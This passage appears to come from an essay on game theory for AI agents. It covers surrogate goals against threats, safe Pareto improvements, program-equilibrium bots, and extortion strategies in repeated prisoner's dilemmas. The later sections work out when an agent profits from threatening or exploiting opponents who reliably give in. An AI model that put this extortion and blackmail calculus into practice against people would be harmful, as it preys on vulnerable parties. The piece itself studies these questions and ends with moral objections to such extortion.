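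Suppose Bob has handed some decisions to an AI agent, and Alice might threaten to spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business unless he leaves the local market. Before she makes any threat, Bob can instruct his agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. She can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting her way. If the agent refuses and she carries out that threat, Bob loses nothing.

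Suppose leaving a market costs Bob $300, the advertisements cost him $1,000, and his agent gives in to 80 percent of threats. Without the surrogate goal, over 100 threats he would lose $24,000 by leaving markets and $20,000 to advertisements. With it, he would lose only the $24,000. In both cases, Alice gets her way 80 times and spends $2,000 on the other 20 threats.

For this to work, burning the money must cost Alice as much as the advertisements would, and it must not harm Bob. The agent must respond to both threats in the same way, and Alice must believe that it will. Bob doesn't need to know how likely she is to make a threat or whether his agent ought to give in. If he instead paid her a fixed sum to leave him alone, he would have to estimate what she could have extracted. Unlike a commitment to refuse all threats, the surrogate goal takes nothing from Alice, so she has no reason to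 stop him from adopting it.

If threatening the surrogate goal works just as well as threatening the advertisements, Alice has no reason to prefer it and may still threaten the advertisements. Bob could make his agent slightly less likely to give in to threats against the advertisements, but this could leave him worse off if Alice doesn't notice the surrogate goal and makes those threats anyway.

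Alice may also doubt that the agent cares about burned money. Burning it wouldn't hurt Bob, so he would like his agent to pretend to care and then ignore the threat. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* warns that if Alice sees through the pretence, she will go back to threatening what Bob really cares about. If the new goal is real and she mistakes it for a trick, Bob is no worse off than before, because his agent still responds to the original threat in the usual way.

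Some threateners have stronger reasons to reject the substitute. A competitor might gain customers from the advertisements, so burning money would be the more expensive threat. A blackmailer who wants to frighten other targets may need them to see somebody suffer.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether agents built on language models could treat threats to burn money like ordinary threats. They wrote 101 scenarios, each pairing an ordinary threat with an equally costly threat to burn money. Two methods worked much better than simply explaining the surrogate goal in the prompt. One was to train the model further on examples. The other was to split the task into three steps: detect a threat to burn money, translate it into the ordinary threat it replaces, and ask the model to respond to the translation without mentioning surrogate goals. Because the model responds only to the translation,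 it can't give in less often on the grounds that the real threat is harmless.

Both methods matched the agent's ordinary responses about equally well, but the three-step method had the fewest side effects, while training and simple prompting sometimes changed the model's behaviour in other situations. All the training experiments used GPT-3.5, a model several generations old, so they are weak evidence of how well current models would do. The tests also do not establish whether a threatener could verify that an agent works this way.

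### Improving a game without agreeing who would win it

Surrogate goals are a special case of the safe Pareto improvements that Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced in 2022. "Safe" means that nobody ends up worse off than in the original game, however the parties would have played it.

This matters because people in a conflict often disagree about who would have won. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give a version of Chicken in which each player expects to dare while the other swerves, and so expects to earn 5. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves would earn each player an average of 3, so neither wants to do it. Even a player who privately expects to lose has a reason to claim otherwise.

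The second player has a third option, conceding, which gives the first player 8 and the second nothing. The second player always does better by swerving, so has no reason to concede in the original game. But the players can include conceding in a binding agreement. They agree on what to do after each possible result of a game with tokens marked "dare" and "swerve", and then play that game.

| Tokens played | Original payoffs | New payoffs | What the players do |
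|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Randomise between a crash and both swerving |
| Only the first dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Second concedes, first pays 3 |
| Only the second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Second concedes, first pays 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Second concedes, first pays 4 |

Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. The advantage of swerving when the other player dares falls from 10 to 5, and the advantage of daring when the other player swerves falls from 2 to 1. Both advantages have halved, so the players should choose as they would have before, and neither is worse off in any row. If they had only softened the crash from −9 to −2, the penalty for daring against a daring opponent would have fallen from 10 to 3 while the reward for daring against a swerving one stayed at 2, so both might have dared more often.

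The argument assumes that players never choose an option that is always worse than another, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. Both assumptions are plausible for careful players, though a player who thinks the new agreement signals weakness might change tactics.

This method can't improve mechanical blackmail if only the two parties are involved. When there is no threat, or when the target pays, neither party can gain without the other losing, so the new payoffs in both cases must be the same as the old ones. The only rule of the form "multiply by a constant and add another" that leaves two different payoffs unchanged is the one that leaves every payoff unchanged, including the payoffs from the disaster. A surrogate goal avoids this problem because Bob's agent still treats the burned money as a loss, although Bob doesn't.

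Sauerberg and Oesterheld also allow contracts with an outsider, which make improvements possible in almost any game where the total payoff can vary. Suppose everyone thinks there is a 1 percent chance that a blackmail dispute will end in disaster, costing each side $1,000,000. The parties could agree that in that event, instead of harming each other, they will each pay the outsider $1,000,000. The outsider should be willing to pay up to $20,000 in advance for this contract. If the two parties split that sum, each is $10,000 better off whatever happens, and has the same reasons as before to pay, refuse or threaten. But the outsider has to trust them not to settle secretly and keep the $20,000.

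*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) applies the idea to agents that act through programs able to read each other. Each side keeps its usual bargaining program but adds a renegotiation procedure. If both sides have added the procedure and their usual programs would produce a wasteful outcome, they switch to one that is better for both. The two systems in Kokotajlo's story, for example, could keep their incompatible standards of fairness and still replace their war with something less destructive.

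Token games and outside contracts require both parties to sign an agreement before the conflict, so a target can't use them against a blackmailer it hasn't met. Renegotiation also requires both sides to prepare in advance. A target can adopt a surrogate goal on its own, but the threatener must learn of it before choosing what to threaten.

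## When should an agent exploit an opponent that can be exploited?

An agent that can predict others could use its predictions to sell boxes to causal agents, send letters to evidential ones, or threaten anyone who is sure to pay. Whether it should exploit them in these ways is easiest to study in a prisoner's dilemma between programs that read each other's code before they choose. As when the CDT agent met its copy, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If they choose differently, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

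### Programs that prove things about each other

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, compare four such programs:

- *CooperateBot* always cooperates.
- *DefectBot* always defects.
- *FairBot* cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.
- *PrudentBot* cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and would defect against DefectBot. Otherwise, it defects.

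The proofs use Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, which can also express statements about programs and proofs. A program is unexploitable if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. FairBot is unexploitable as long as Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, because it cooperates only when it has a proof that its opponent will too.

What two FairBots do when they meet is less obvious. Each needs a proof that the other will cooperate before it cooperates itself, so neither seems able to cooperate first. Critch (2016) reports in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he had seen face this question, himself included, all got it wrong at first.

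The two FairBots cooperate, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If Peano arithmetic can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. This is stranger than it sounds. It seems safe to say that the Riemann hypothesis is true if it has a proof, but anyone who could prove even that much within the system could also prove the hypothesis. The argument for FairBot takes four steps:

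1. Suppose there is a proof that both FairBots cooperate. Each would then find a proof that the other cooperates, and so would cooperate itself.
2. So if "both FairBots cooperate" is provable, it is true. Peano arithmetic can establish this from the two programs' code.
3. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic can therefore prove that both FairBots cooperate.
4. Each FairBot finds this proof and cooperates.

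The two programs don't have to be copies, or even be written in the same programming language. The original FairBot might search for a proof forever, but Critch proved a version of the theorem for programs that check only proofs up to a certain length. Two of these bounded FairBots also cooperate if the limit is high enough. According to Levine's *Math for AI safety* (2026), how high the limit must be is an open problem. Levine also describes programs that simulate their opponents instead of looking for proofs. These programs occasionally act without simulating, so that two of them don't simulate each other forever.

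What the program tries to prove affects both whether it cooperates with copies of itself and whether it can be exploited. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) considers a more trusting program, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Löb's theorem now leads two copies to defect rather than cooperate. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, prove that a bounded FairBot with the same limit on proof length exploits this program, whose default of cooperating makes it vulnerable.

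### Why PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot

FairBot gets 2 from CooperateBot but could have got 3 by defecting. PrudentBot's second test identifies opponents that can be exploited this way. CooperateBot fails the test because it would cooperate even with DefectBot. FairBot passes because it would never find a proof that DefectBot cooperates. The table shows what the program in each row gets from each opponent.

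| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Against an equal mixture of the four, PrudentBot averages 2, FairBot 1.75, DefectBot 1.5 and CooperateBot 1.

PrudentBot has to check how its opponent treats a third party. If it checked only how its opponent treats PrudentBot, it would have to treat FairBot and CooperateBot alike, because both would provably cooperate with it.

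The second test, whether the opponent would stop cooperating with a defector, is also harder than the first, whether it will cooperate. Proving that FairBot defects against DefectBot requires proving that FairBot's search for a proof of DefectBot's cooperation will fail. That requires assuming that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Peano arithmetic can't prove. PrudentBot therefore uses a stronger system for this test, with consistency as an extra axiom. A program with a limited search can't rely on the same fix because, as Duclaux and colleagues explain, proving that a search failed may take a longer proof than the search allowed.

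Barasz and colleagues defend exploiting CooperateBots, programs that always cooperate, against the objection that FairBot is right to cooperate with a program that trusts it. They point out that people exploit CooperateBots all the time. For example, someone with a cold would rather stay at home and not infect anyone, but the virus would benefit if its host went out. The virus could in principle mutate and put its host in hospital, where it might cause an outbreak, but it is very unlikely to. Formally, the two are in a prisoner's dilemma and the virus is cooperating, yet nobody thinks the host should cooperate in return by going out and infecting friends.

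Barasz and colleagues write that the host would have a strategic reason to negotiate with the virus if the virus could predict the host's behaviour and mutate accordingly. They add that if the host cared about viruses as much as about healthy friends, the payoffs would change and the situation would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma.

### How likely must the opponent be to mirror the agent?

Outside these models, an agent usually has to guess whether its opponent's choice depends on its own. Let r be the probability that the opponent mirrors the agent, and suppose that it otherwise cooperates. The agent gets 2 by cooperating. By defecting, it gets

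r × 1 + (1 − r) × 3 = 3 − 2r,

which is more than 2 only if r is below one-half. With r at 30 percent, defecting gives 2.4 on average. At 70 percent, it gives 1.6.

The threshold is the same if an opponent that doesn't mirror the agent always defects. Cooperating then gives 2r and defecting gives 1. With these payoffs, defecting gives 1 more than cooperating against any fixed choice, so the threshold doesn't depend on what an unresponsive opponent does.

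The threshold depends on the payoffs. Against an opponent that otherwise cooperates, it is the extra payoff from defecting on a cooperator rather than cooperating, divided by the difference between the payoffs for defecting on a cooperator and for mutual defection. Duclaux and colleagues use 3 for defecting on a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. With these payoffs, the agent should defect only if r is below one-third, because it loses more when the opponent mirrors its defection.

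Decision theories differ on what counts as mirroring. CDT requires the agent's choice to cause the opponent's, EDT accepts any correlation that remains given what the agent knows, and FDT requires logical dependence. In the 1960s, Anatol Rapoport argued that two players who know each other to be rational should cooperate because they will reach the same conclusion. In effect, he assumed that r is close to 1, which is plausible for copies but much less plausible for two people who merely consider themselves rational.

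A record of matching choices doesn't show that r is high. CooperateBot matches every cooperator it meets, yet its r is zero. To estimate r, the agent needs to know how the opponent behaves towards defectors.

### Extortion in a repeated game

When two players meet many times, an exploiter can do better than always defecting. She can cooperate just often enough to make cooperation worthwhile for the other player. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) shows how to do this systematically. Most of its results are derived for prisoner's dilemmas in general and illustrated with the standard payoffs for the repeated game: 5 for defecting on a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector.

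The extorter looks only at the previous round. She chooses an extortion factor, say 3, which fixes how much more than the mutual-defection payoff of 1 each player gets:

her average − 1 = 3 × (his average − 1).

She can enforce this relation whatever strategy he uses. The table gives one strategy that enforces it. A player's surplus is their payoff minus 1.

| Previous round | Her surplus | His surplus | Her surplus minus 3 × his | Her next move |
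|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | Switches to defecting with probability 4/26 |
| Only she cooperated | −1 | 4 | −13 | Switches to defecting with probability 13/26 |
| Only he cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7 | Switches to cooperating with probability 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | Keeps defecting |

The strategy works because the switching probabilities match the numbers in the fourth column. Over a long game, she must switch to cooperating about as often as she switches to defecting, since she can't do either twice in a row. The positive and negative entries in the fourth column therefore cancel out on average, so her surplus averages three times his.

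The more he cooperates, the more both of them get, so his best reply is to cooperate in every round. She then cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11. He averages 7/11 × 3 = 1.91, and she averages 7/11 × 3 + 4/11 × 5 = 3.73, more than the 3 she would get if both always cooperated. Remembering more than the last round wouldn't help him, since Press and Dyson prove that a longer memory gives a player no advantage over one with a shorter memory.

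A higher factor raises her score, up to a limit of 4.33, but it lowers his best score towards 1 and gives him less reason to cooperate. A factor of 1 makes the shares equal. Tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's previous move, is one of the strategies that enforce this.

Press and Dyson distinguish an "evolutionary" player, who adjusts his strategy to raise his own score without considering that the extortioner might change hers, from a player with a theory of mind. In their simulations with an extortion factor of 5, every evolutionary player ended up giving the extortioner the highest score her strategy allows. A player with a theory of mind realises that she might respond to him, so he can refuse to cooperate until she offers better terms. Against an extortion factor of 3, he loses 0.91 per round by constantly refusing, while she loses 2.73. This makes the game an ultimatum game with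 the extortioner as the proposer.

As with probabilistic refusal, he only has to make extortion worse for her than fair play, which he can do without refusing completely. If he cooperates less often and keeps his own average just under 1.67, hers stays just under the 3 she would get from fair play. He gets about 0.24 less per round than if he gave in. This works only if she is watching and willing to adapt. If she has fixed her strategy and, as Press and Dyson put it, "gone to lunch", he gives up the 0.24 without changing her behavior. As in a commitment race, the outcome depends on which of them adapts to the other.

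### Does extortion work in populations and on people?

Extorters do badly against each other because each waits for the other to cooperate, and both end up with a score of 1. *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) summarises earlier theoretical work showing that more cooperative strategies can easily invade a population of extorters. Extorters succeed only under special conditions, for example if they adapt more slowly than their opponents. Generous strategies evolve under a much wider range of conditions. They enforce a similar relation between the scores, but never give the generous player more than the opponent.

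Hilbe and colleagues also had 60 students play 60 rounds each against a computer program, without telling them what their opponent was. The program used either an extortionate or a generous strategy. In both cases, a student would have earned the most by always cooperating. The extortionate programs beat their human opponents, but the students cooperated with them only 34 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for the generous programs. The generous programs therefore earned over 18 percent more than the extortionate ones.

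The students gave up money to punish extortion. When they cooperated 10 percent less with the more extortionate program, its earnings fell by €0.029 per round and their own by €0.011. In the last ten rounds, a third of those who faced extortion didn't cooperate at all.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, repeated the experiment with 256 students, varying its length and whether the students knew they were playing a computer. When students knew and played 500 rounds, the extortionate program earned 2.94 per round and the generous one 2.26. In the last 60 of those rounds, the extortionate program averaged 3.13, more than it would have earned from mutual cooperation. When students knew but played only 60 rounds, the two programs earned about the same. When students didn't know, the generous program earned more at both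 lengths.

This is roughly what Press and Dyson's argument predicts, since punishing an opponent that can't change is pointless. Given enough time to learn, the students who knew they faced a program mostly stopped punishing it. But Wang and colleagues point out that people may also expect less fairness from a machine, so the experiment doesn't show that the students were reasoning about whether punishment could work.

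In both earlier experiments, a computer did the extorting. Becks and Milinski (2019), in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, had people play each other for 49 rounds. Without a bonus, no clear extorters emerged, and nine players played in a way that fit a generous strategy. When a player could win €10 by earning at least 10 percent more than the partner, some behaved like extorters and didn't become more cooperative when their partners retaliated. Not counting the bonus, these players earned less than the generous players in the no-bonus games, so extortion was profitable only because of the bonus.

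In some games, people try to extort even without such a bonus. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo found in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (2021) that these attempts succeeded only in games where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, the attempts made cooperation break down. An exploiter who wanted the highest total payoff against people able to punish her would usually have done better in these experiments by being generous.

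### Exploiting without becoming exploitable

An exploiter also risks being exploited. Suppose an opponent in rock-paper-scissors, played for $1 a round, chooses rock half the time and each of the other moves a quarter of the time. Always playing paper against him wins $0.25 per round on average. But if he notices, or was only pretending to favor rock, he can switch to scissors and win $1 every round while she keeps playing paper. If she instead chooses each move at random a third of the time, she breaks even on average whatever he does, so she avoids this risk but gains nothing from his preference for rock.

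*Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) describes safe exploitation, in which a player tries to profit from an opponent's mistakes while still guaranteeing at least the value of the game. That value is the average payoff a player can secure against any opponent. In 2015, Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm studied how to do this in repeated zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. According to *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026), Ganzfried and Sandholm's strategies use an explicit safety allowance, informed by a model of the opponent and the history of play.

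Suppose the opponent has a fourth move that loses $1 to anything. Whenever he plays it, he gives the exploiter $1 more than she could have guaranteed herself, and this becomes her allowance. She can then risk playing paper for one round, because the most she can lose is that dollar. Lucky wins don't add to the allowance, because unlucky losses cancel them out on average. If he never plays the fourth move, she never gets an allowance and has to leave his tendency to play rock unexploited.

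In large games such as poker, players know only approximately optimal strategies and so can't guarantee the full value of the game. Jeary and Turrini therefore measure safety against the worst result the player's own strategy allows.

A threatener could apply the same idea, although blackmail isn't a zero-sum game. She can guarantee herself zero by making no threats. If she demands $1,000 each time and loses $5,000 when an automatic threat fails, five payments would cover the possible loss from one more threat. But she would have to risk $5,000 on her first threat before she had won anything, so a threatener who insisted on this kind of safety would never start.

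For games that aren't zero-sum, *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) suggests a less strict approach: assume that the opponent follows the agent's model of it with some probability and otherwise plays its best response. An agent planning a threat then has to decide how much to trust its model of the target.

### Should an agent that refuses threats make them?

An agent can both refuse threats and make them without contradicting itself. It refuses when a policy of refusal deters threats. By the same kind of calculation, it has reason to threaten a target that would pay regardless of what the agent does. Barasz and colleagues quote the economist Ken Binmore's view that "rational behavior should include the capacity to exploit bad play by the opponents". Paying a blackmailer who would not have threatened a refuser seems to be an example of such bad play.

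Consider an agent that never pays and threatens only those it can prove will pay. It collects $1,000 from each of them and leaves refusers alone, including its own copies. If every agent followed this policy, nobody would pay or make threats, so the policy can't be criticised on the grounds that universal adoption would be disastrous.

The comparison with PrudentBot supports this argument less than it seems to, because threatening carries a risk that defecting doesn't. A defector gets at least 1 whatever the opponent does, which is more than a cooperator can be sure of. A threatener who mistakes a refuser for someone who will pay loses k, when she could have had zero by doing nothing. So PrudentBot can defect when in doubt, but a threatener should hold back unless the target's probability of paying is above k/(c + k).

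A threatener can rarely examine all of her target's code. Duclaux and colleagues study programs that receive only partial information about each other, and find that a version of the bounded FairBot can then be exploited because its opponent may not be the program it appears to be. They also prove that if each player can change what its program does without the other being able to tell, the pure equilibria give the same outcomes as in the ordinary game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection.

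Testing a target has the same weakness. A target that has paid ten small demands may refuse a large one, and a program that behaves one way on test inputs can behave differently on others. Threatening people who only seem weak is riskiest when carrying out the threat is very expensive. In mechanical blackmail, for example, the profit disappears if about one in 1,000 apparent payers refuses.

Observers who see an agent exploit a payer learn something about that agent and may respond to it. Barasz and colleagues show that whenever two programs of the type they study behave differently, a third program could cooperate with one and defect against the other. So a program could punish PrudentBot for defecting against CooperateBot. PrudentBot gains 1 from that defection. It loses 1 if an observer that would have cooperated with it defects instead and it defects in return, so one such observer is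 enough to cancel the gain.

Barasz and colleagues don't expect programs that reward or punish in contrived ways to arise naturally. But people seem to dislike dealing with exploiters. After their experiment, Becks and Milinski asked players whether they would like to play with their partner again, on a scale from 1 ("very much") to 7 ("not at all"). Generous players received an average rating of 2.0. Extorters averaged 5.1 when only one player in each pair could win the bonus, but 3.5, which is fairly neutral, when both could. Each average comes from only about ten players, so these results are only suggestive.

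Observers who are potential victims can have the opposite effect, as with the blackmailer who ruins one refuser to frighten 1,500 onlookers into paying.

*Targets that reform.* A payer may learn to refuse after a threat, or stop dealing with the threatener altogether. Suppose an opponent in the prisoner's dilemma cooperates until the agent defects, and afterwards always defects. If d is the chance that there will be another round after each one, cooperating throughout gives a total of

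2/(1 − d),

while defecting throughout gives

3 + d/(1 − d).

Defecting is better only if d is below one-half. This is the same threshold as for r, because an opponent that reforms is in effect mirroring the agent with a delay. An opponent that will never meet the agent again cannot mirror it this way.

A threatener risks relying on outdated information. An agent that paid last month may since have hired a trustee or changed its policy, and her earlier threats gave it a reason to do so. She also has to find new payers if the old ones go out of business. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight programs, in which the more successful programs became more common. DefectBot can invade a population of only CooperateBots, but from random starting mixtures, every simulated population ended in full cooperation. The exploiters died out, and in most cases some CooperateBots survived among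 the bounded FairBots. The result depends on which programs take part. PrudentBot, which was not one of the eight, exploits CooperateBot but still cooperates with FairBot, so it would not have died out for the reason the other exploiters did.

*Choices linked to the agent's own.* Other agents that reason in the same way may also decide to threaten payers. If the agent itself always refuses, selective threateners will leave it alone. But it may depend on others who pay, such as a partner whose losses it shares. Suppose that for each threat the agent makes, there is a probability r that a linked agent makes the same threat against this partner. If a fraction f of threats fail, the agent gains

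(1 − f) × c − f × k

from its own threat, and a threat against its partner costs it

(1 − f) × c + f × D.

If threats never fail, the agent gains c and loses r × c on average, so threatening is worthwhile whenever r is below 1. Even rare failures lower this threshold sharply when the damage is large. In mechanical blackmail with a failure rate of 0.05 percent, the agent gains $499.50 from its own threat and loses $1,499.50 from a threat against its partner, so it should make the threat only if r is below one-third.

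### Moral objections are separate

The strategic objections give a threatener no reason to stop if her target is certain to pay, can't change, has no allies and will never tell anyone, and if no other agent's choice is linked to hers. Most people would still think it wrong to extort money from someone so helpless. Their objection is moral, so showing that the threat won't backfire doesn't answer it.

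Suppose an agent cares about its opponent and values each unit the opponent gets at w units of its own. Against CooperateBot, it gets 2 + 2w by cooperating and 3 by defecting, so it should cooperate if w is above one-half. Threatening a target who is sure to pay is different, because the payment only moves money from one side to the other. If the payment is c, the threatener's net gain is c × (1 − w), which is positive if w is below 1. Moderate concern for others would therefore stop an agent from exploiting CooperateBot but not from threatening a reliable payer, unless the payment hurts the target more than it benefits the threatener, as it often would if the target is poor.

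Many moral views hold that people have a right not to face extortionate threats, however much someone else would gain by making them. An agent with such a view has a reason not to make these threats, and that reason doesn't depend on k, on observers or on how the target would respond.

An agent that refuses threats only because refusing leaves it better off has no general reason to avoid exploiting opponents who give in. An agent that refuses because it believes nobody should profit from extortion does have such a reason, but it may then also have to refuse when paying would leave it better off.
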